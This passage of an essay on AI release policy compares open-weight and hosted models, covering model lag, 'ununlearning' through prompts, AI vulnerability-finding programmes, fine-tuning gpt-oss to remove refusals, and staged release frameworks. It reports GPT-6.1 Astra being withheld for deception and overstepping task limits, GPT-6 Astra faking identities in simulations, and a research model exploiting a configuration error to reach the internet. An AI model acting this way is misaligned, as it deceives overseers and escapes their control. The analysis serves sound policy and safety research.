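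Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed the frontier in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These estimates agree fairly well, but each has a margin of error of at least a month or two. When both models score near the maximum on a test, the lag looks too short because the test can't measure the full gap between them. Epoch AI found that this had hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. A single estimate also doesn't show how the lag varies between skills. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By that measure, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with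 Mythos Preview overall, although Fasano and colleagues consider it comparable at building exploits autonomously.

The lag does not count the time a closed model spends inside a company before release. This makes little difference to defenders outside the company, since they cannot start work until they get access. Price also matters to them. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the open model, and about $85 with the Opus models, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could afford nearly twice as many attempts on the same budget.

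### Putting removed knowledge back through the prompt

Training a rival model takes money and hardware, but someone who has an edited model may be able to restore what was removed just by putting the right text in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, start from the fact that a language model can use information in its prompt even if it never saw that information in training. Suppose a developer has removed everything a model knew about tigers but left its knowledge of cats, stripes and large animals. If a user writes that a tiger is a large striped cat, the model can again answer many questions about tigers.

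Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". It works even against a perfect edit, one that leaves the weights as if the model had never trained on text about tigers, because the edit controls only what the model learned in training. They conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from using forbidden knowledge also needs to filter its inputs and outputs. Only whoever hosts the model can enforce such filters.

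A search tool makes ununlearning easier because the model can look for the missing text itself, so the user does not have to know what is missing. This works only if someone has written the knowledge down where the model can reach it, and if the model can apply it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt, but answering questions about a paper is much easier than repeating the experiment.

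### Can software be uninvented?

Nuclear weapons raise the same question about unwritten knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenged the common view that humanity can never get rid of the knowledge of how to build them. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today). People pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working together.

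MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. If all design work stopped, and the designers trained no successors, that knowledge would disappear as they retired and died. The published physics would remain, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to work out much of the rest again. They say the weapons would then have been uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense, because a later programme would be closer to reinvention than to copying.

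According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union later obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own until 1949. Missing know-how explains only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium.

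A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone can copy a file without understanding what is in it. An experienced hacker may sense where a program is likely to be weak without being able to explain how. If training gives a model a similar sense, it becomes part of the file, and people who could never have learned it can use it by running the model. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on knowledge that dies with the people who have it, so it does not apply to published weights.

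The tacit-knowledge argument applies better to making a model than to using one. Training a leading model probably takes much tacit knowledge, such as how to choose the data or rescue a training run that is going wrong. If a company deleted an unreleased model and its staff moved on to other work, someone else would have to rediscover what they knew. But uninvention also requires everyone else to stop, and at present several companies in at least two countries are training such models and teaching new staff how to do it. Deletion therefore delays others by roughly their lag behind the leader, which is months, while MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind a loss of knowledge that takes a generation.

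In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats tacit knowledge as one part of a larger system. On this view, making disarmament hard to reverse also means dismantling the materials and institutions behind the weapons and changing what the weapons mean to people. AI's closest equivalent to plutonium is the hardware for training the largest models, which is expensive and comes from few suppliers. Controls on this hardware could slow the training of new models, but running an existing model takes much less hardware than training one.

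The need for tacit knowledge should still protect against some dangers that depend on physical work. A model can describe a laboratory procedure, but the user has to carry it out, and part of the skill required comes only with practice. This need protects less against hacking, because the model can do the work itself, as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have done in tests.

### Repairing software during the lag

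Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about withholding Mythos. The case for withholding it is that a delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it fixing what the capability threatens. For any one flaw, this succeeds if

T_find + T_check + T_fix + T_install < lag

where the terms on the left are the times needed to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix, and get the fix onto users' machines.

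Finding flaws has gone fastest. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes the results. The table gives its running totals as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
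| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a new release | 629 |

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because they had asked for unchecked findings.

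Fixing flaws is slower still. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported 3,491 more and maintainers fixed 532 more. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 that remained in November would take nearly four years, about seven times the longest current estimate of the lag. The pace may improve, since the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12% and many of the reports were recent.

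VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings over the same period. It also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and questions the claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. Maintainers of curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity.

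In *Glasswing*, a German-language analysis, Cornelißen (2026) checked these figures against Anthropic's. VulnCheck's 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list of findings. The 629 also include flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report, so 629 is the better measure of repairs. The 94.2% covers only the roughly one-sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it treats duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix as real. Neither company's figures include what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products, so outsiders cannot tell how much Glasswing achieved in total. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

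VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and every false or exaggerated report takes time away from repairs. Cornelißen cites figures showing that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Cornelißen's own project is much smaller and checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of 120 flaws.

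VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have repaired them in time, so the number does not show how useful the programme was.

It is also uncertain how much of the repair work needed a withheld model. At 21 large organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI cautions that the increase may partly reflect a sharp rise in spending, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. If so, a developer could help defenders by paying for searches that use public models, and withhold only the ability to write exploits.

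Defenders also have less time before attackers find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that other people are rediscovering the flaws Anthropic finds more often as models improve. From January 2027, the company will therefore publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and most others after 45. Maintainers may work faster knowing the deadline, but if they miss it, Anthropic will publish the flaw while their users are still exposed. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, where repairs can take much longer.

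A fix can help an attacker. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but had not yet sent to users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A user could have lost passwords and private files just by opening a web page. Mozilla could give attackers less time by keeping such fixes private until the update is ready, but users who delay installing it would still be exposed.

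## Can fixes after release replace a decision before it?

A developer with a finished model can keep testing it, or release it and repair whatever goes wrong. Most companies do some of both. They disagree about how much testing they can skip if they expect to repair the model later.

### The case for relying on later fixes

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers think of. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive testing could not rule out with confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Testing is also getting harder because,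 as Tse and colleagues note, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Real use reveals some problems that testing misses, because a large public tries things that no tester would. For example, outsiders found after release that GPT-4o flattered users excessively.

Each extra week of testing also leaves people without what the model could do for them. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights that a hosted model cannot easily match. An organisation can run the model on its own premises, so sensitive data never leaves the building. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt the model themselves, and security teams can use it to find flaws without depending on a few providers.

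A host can also correct a mistake for every user at once. If mistakes are easy to correct, a few more weeks of testing achieve little.

### The case against

Harm usually starts before anyone notices it. A fix comes only after someone misuses the model, the host detects the misuse, and engineers find a change that works. People planning an attack try to hide their plans. Someone who asks for help with a pathogen may not act on the answers for months, and by then they may no longer need the model, since a filter added later does not erase what they have learned.

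The fix may also be incomplete. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without dealing with the problem's cause. A little more training can also often revive what edits to the weights removed.

Because tests can miss things, a developer has a reason to release a hosted model carefully and watch what happens. But the developer cannot watch how people use an open-weight model after they download it, and anything the tests missed is permanently in their files. A developer that doubts its own tests therefore has a reason to keep the weights on its servers for longer.

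### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how much the type of release matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability its developer doesn't know about. If it does, people use it to cause 10 units of harm a week for 26 weeks, after which defenders have adapted. A unit could be a million dollars of damage. If the developer publishes the weights, no fix reaches the people causing harm, so the expected harm is

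0.10 × 10 × 26 = 26 units

If the developer hosts the model instead, suppose it takes 3 weeks to find and repair the problem, and the fix stops 90% of the harm. That leaves 1 unit a week for the other 23 weeks:

0.10 × (10 × 3 + 1 × 23) = 5.3 units

Now suppose the developer can run a 4-week test first. The test catches 80% of dangerous cases, and the developer does not release a model that fails. The test prevents 80% of the expected harm:

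open release: 0.80 × 26 = 20.8 units, or 5.2 per week of delay

hosted release: 0.80 × 5.3 = 4.24 units, or 1.06 per week of delay

The test is worth running if society loses less than these amounts from a week's delay. If society loses 2 units for each week without the model, the developer should test before publishing the weights, for a net gain of 12.8 units. But it should release a hosted model immediately, because testing first would save 4.24 units and lose 8.

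The value of the test per week of delay follows from one formula:

value = q · p · h · [d + (1 − f)(T − d)] / w

Here q is the share of dangerous cases that the test catches, p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and h is the weekly harm if it is. T is how many weeks the harm would last without a fix, d is how many weeks the fix takes, f is the share of harm it stops, and w is the length of the test in weeks. For open weights, no fix arrives, so d equals T. The table changes one assumption at a time.

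| Assumption changed | Value per week, open | Value per week, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| Chance of danger is 1% instead of 10% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Test catches 40% instead of 80% | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Fix takes 8 weeks instead of 3 | 5.2 | 1.96 |
| Fix stops 50% instead of 90% | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Harm lasts 104 weeks instead of 26 | 20.8 | 2.62 |

The chance of danger and the quality of the test affect both columns equally. The speed and quality of the fix matter only for the hosted model, while the duration of the harm matters most for open weights. Three weeks is a plausible repair time because Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in just under three weeks, though it kept the model off during that time.

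Assuming that harm is steady from week to week favours fixes after release. If all 260 units came from one attack in the first week, the fix would arrive too late, and the hosted release would also cause 26 expected units of harm. A capability that could contribute to a single catastrophe therefore justifies much the same testing for either kind of release.

The example also ignores false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models, and each mistake causes a loss of 20 units through further delay. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8 units, which reduces the test's value for the hosted model from 4.24 to 2.44. Nobody knows the chance of danger or the weekly harm for a leading model, so a developer can use this kind of calculation to see which estimates matter, but not to settle the decision.

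### Marginal risk

Developers of open models can reply that 26 units overstates the harm their release would cause, because some of that harm would happen anyway. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing tools, an idea Kapoor and colleagues applied to open models in 2024. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, publishing another adds little risk. Without this comparison, a developer might have to withhold a model because it repeats what is in a textbook.

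Suppose another company will publish an equally dangerous model in 10 weeks. The marginal risk of the first release is then only 10 weeks of harm, or 10 expected units, and the test is worth 2 units per week of delay instead of 5.2. At the current lag of roughly four to seven months, a developer who published the weights of a leading closed model would be responsible for about 17 to 30 weeks of harm.

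How much a model adds depends on what the developer compares it with, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. A model may add a lot compared with a web search, a little compared with the best open-weight model, and nothing compared with a closed model whose filters block most dangerous requests. The last comparison is misleading because attackers cannot freely use the capabilities that the filters block.

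Small increases can also add up. Suppose every developer agrees to publish only models that score at most 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. After ten releases, the best open-weight model could score 30 points higher without anyone breaking the rule. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this and advise developers to also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what other models exist.

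An absolute limit stops the climb only if most developers keep to it. A company that holds back alone gives up the benefits of its release and may prevent little harm. Marginal risk is therefore a fair measure of what one developer's restraint would achieve, but a poor basis for a rule that every developer follows.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues used both kinds of comparison before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests. An attacker can remove refusals, so the OpenAI team altered the model as an attacker might and measured the result. They assumed a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing and access to specialist data, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

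The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. They separately trained a second version to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist material, a web browser and the data that had been used to stop the first version from refusing. They trained a third on 264 practice problems from hacking competitions.

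For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Filters and monitoring can help reduce the risk only on a hosted model, so it mattered whether the altered gpt-oss would stay below o3.

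In biology, it mostly did. On four internal tests, the model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It matched or slightly beat the best open-weight rival on three of the tests, and clearly beat every open-weight rival on the fourth, which covered troubleshooting laboratory procedures. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

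The cybersecurity training achieved little. The score on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed every attempt unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set.

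OpenAI researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights, along with factors such as threat models and available safeguards.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way. But a real attacker might do better than OpenAI's team. The team used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

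A worst-case test is also limited to the methods available at the time, and attackers can apply better training methods and agent software to the same weights years later. This hardly matters now for gpt-oss, because newer open-weight models have far surpassed it. In 2025, none of the models could complete a simulated network attack unaided, but in December 2026 AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so on different networks. The study's reassuring results on hacking therefore applied to one model and provide little evidence about open release in general.

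### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a hosted model due in October 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the tests it failed included some on honesty. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what a task allowed.

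Here OpenAI was concerned about what the model might do while working for an honest user, whereas with gpt-oss it had studied what a malicious user could do with the model. A filter for harmful requests offers little protection in this case, because the request may be harmless. If the model also gives a false account of its actions, the host may take longer to discover what happened. The three-week repair time in the worked example could then be too short, even though the model is hosted.

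OpenAI held the model back but said it would build later versions on the same base model while it tried to correct the failings. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users waited weeks for an improved model.

Jackson agrees with the decision but objects that OpenAI made it alone. A company earns more when it has the best model on the market, and as soon as they heard about the delay, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A competitor might not show the same restraint. Several of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre also want independent oversight or regulation. One of them, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. Baronchelli adds that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm, so outsiders cannot tell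 how good the decision was.

A decision about a new model also leaves older ones in use. Jackson points to an AISI report from the same day on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Customers kept using Astra while OpenAI held back its successor.

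### OpenAI's November rules

On November 18, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules divide a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

- During research, models train without live internet access in isolated computing environments. Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of these environments to test them. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
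- Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also examine its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

Part of this was already in place for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. The reviews start this early because models can cause harm before any customer has access. In July, OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

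OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

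OpenAI also accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases, but it still makes the final decision itself. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. These arrangements do not answer Jackson's objection.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step and can change its plans along the way. Casper and colleagues recommend this for open-weight models because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Developers often stage the release of hosted models too. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

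Each stage can reveal different problems.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves during real work, and whether monitors notice unsafe actions | Yes |
| Selected partners | How much the model helps experts with real systems | Yes |
| Public hosted service | Unexpected uses, new jailbreaks and patterns of abuse | Yes, though customers may depend on it |
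| Hosted fine-tuning | How easily customers' training weakens safeguards | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | What people do with altered copies, if they make it public | No |

The numbers from the worked example give a sense of what staging can achieve. Suppose the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing wrong. In 70% of dangerous cases, real use exposes the capability in time for a fix after 3 weeks, and the developer keeps the model hosted. In the other 30%, nobody notices and the weights go out. The expected harm is

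0.70 × 5.3 + 0.30 × 26 ≈ 11.5 units

This is less than half of the 26 units from immediate open release. Adding the 4-week test would lower it to about 2.3, if real use is as likely to expose the dangers the test missed as it is to expose others. It is probably less likely, since a capability that expert testers missed may be hard for anyone else to notice.

Staging fails if the stages are too short. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days, which was not long enough for AISI's detailed results to arrive, and its promise of a publication date made stopping awkward. A developer can avoid this by announcing which findings would cancel the next stage instead of a date.

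Hosted use also doesn't fully show what will happen after the weights are public. Working filters and refusals hide what the model could do without them, and partners chosen for their trustworthiness will not behave like attackers. The developer therefore still needs to run a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, before making the weights public.

### Frameworks for deciding on open weights

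Three publications from 2026 deal with different parts of the decision to publish weights. Only Tse and colleagues set out a full procedure. They consider how people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a well-resourced team has altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
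- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted users, or host it while deciding about the weights.
- In the red zone, the model crosses a limit that Tse and colleagues consider unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If this emerges only after publication, hosting sites, governments and defenders have to deal with the consequences.

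A capability acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open-weight one, so open-weight models have lower capability limits. How thoroughly a developer tests a model depends on how it compares with leading closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only simple checks.

The procedure has no formula for weighing the four factors, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerance for risk may reach different conclusions about the same model. Measuring against closed models also brings back the problem of accumulating risk, because a model far below the best closed one may still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit.

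*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues use four broad types, from ordinary users to well-resourced groups, which differ mainly in computing skill and resources. The six attributes can distinguish a virologist who has little computing power from a programmer who knows no biology, and a model might help the two in very different ways. The developer would describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, which makes it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results. The taxonomy does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

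Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to test a model against tampering and how to run a staged release, but they offer no decision rule. Tse and colleagues' procedure depends on methods from this list, since a developer has to estimate what altered copies could do before choosing a zone. If the estimate is too low, the developer may put a model that belongs in the red zone in the green one and find out only after people have downloaded it.

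These frameworks are also voluntary. A developer that concludes its model belongs in the red zone can still publish the weights unless a law or government order prevents it.
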